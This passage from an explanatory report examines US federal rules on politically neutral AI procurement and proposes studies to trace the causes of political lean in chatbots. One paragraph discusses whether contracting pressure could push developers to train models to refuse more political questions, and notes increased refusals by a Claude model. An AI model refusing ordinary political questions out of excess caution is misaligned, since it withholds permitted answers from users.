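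Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments", unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. Because the rule covers only intentional encoding, it excludes most of the causes of political lean that researchers have proposed. If a lean came from web text or from annotators' unexamined preferences, the developer might not have broken the rule. The order directs that vendors be allowed to meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. An openly partisan model might therefore qualify more easily than a model whose developer had hidden a mild lean.

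In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires agencies to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. For more sensitive uses, they can also request system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. One suggested test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules.

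The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

The rules have since weakened in one large part of the government. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, wrote a standard contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft, Will (2026) reported in August in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The final version dropped the ban on partisan judgments and nearly all mentions of the "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable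 efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, saw the changes as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said people could interpret "ideological content" in very different ways (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

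The Pentagon has stayed closer to the original order. In an October 20 memo, it described compliance as mandatory and gave its buyers template contract language based on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may therefore have to meet the stricter version anyway.

### Whether the order changed any models

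*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that the order makes federal contracting a way to discipline developers whose models serve progressive goals, because people will always dispute what counts as political bias. This pressure could work even if the government never cancels a contract. A company that doesn't know what officials will count as bias might move its model to the right to be safe, or train it to refuse more political questions.

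It is unknown whether this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests within four months of the order, but both had been working on neutrality before the order. Brookings gave no evidence that the order caused Claude Sonnet 4.5 to refuse more political questions than its predecessor. ChatGPT still leaned left in the Post's test eleven months after Trump signed the order, though the lean might have been stronger without it.

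To look for an effect, researchers could track models from companies that sell to the federal government alongside models from companies that don't, such as DeepSeek. If only the first group moved to the right, federal purchasing would be a plausible reason, although American companies were under other political pressures too. Researchers could also compare a company's government product with its consumer chatbot, but if both use the same model, the order could affect them equally and the comparison wouldn't show it.

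### Separating law, customers, language and culture

Bladon and Bent tested four Chinese model families, all from companies subject to the same law, but the chat models' scores ranged from −0.72 to +2.91. Nationality therefore can't have a uniform effect, at least on downloaded models and on disputes that don't involve the most sensitive subjects. Each company's own decisions must matter a great deal, whether or not it made them for political reasons.

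Companies in different countries sometimes build on the same model, so researchers can compare the effects of their training. Silma, one of the two Arab models in the study of political figures, is a version of Google's Gemma that a Saudi company trained further. It was at the conservative nationalist end of the scale, while Google's Gemini was near the other end. That gap can't be attributed to the Saudi company's training alone, because Gemini and Gemma are different models and each model's average covered only the languages it supported. Researchers could isolate the effect of that training by putting the same questions to Silma and the original Gemma in both Arabic and English. Any difference between the two models would then come from the Saudi company's training, not from Google's pretraining.

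To test the market's influence, researchers need to compare products from the same company. A Chinese developer might offer one chatbot in mainland China and another abroad, and also publish the model for anyone to download. Researchers could ask all three the same questions in Chinese. If the downloaded model answered a question that the mainland chatbot did not, a filter or system prompt would be the likely reason. If the mainland and foreign chatbots ran on differently trained models, the company would have adapted the model itself to the market.

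That comparison still wouldn't separate the effect of the law from that of the customers, because both differ between countries. Researchers could also compare a chatbot's answers before and after a law took effect. China's rules took effect in August 2023, when companies had the same customers, staff and main language as the month before. If an existing chatbot's answers changed around that date, and only on subjects the rules cover, that would suggest the law was the cause. Companies knew about the draft rules from April 2023, so researchers would need answers from before then, and few people were saving them.

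Another comparison is between a company's chatbots for mainland China, Taiwan and Singapore, whose users read Chinese but live under different laws. If the models favoured Beijing equally in all three markets, training text or the company's habits would be a more likely direct cause than mainland law. If only the mainland version did so, law or local demand would be more likely. Surveys could then show whether mainland customers prefer those answers.

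The developers' culture is the hardest of the four to isolate because employees usually share a country and a language with many of their customers. To isolate it on a small scale, researchers could recruit AI company staff in China and the United States, have both groups write English answers to the same prompts under the same instructions, and fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each group's answers. If the two copies then gave different answers about Hong Kong or healthcare, the direct cause could not be law, customers or pretraining text, though all three might have shaped the writers' opinions.
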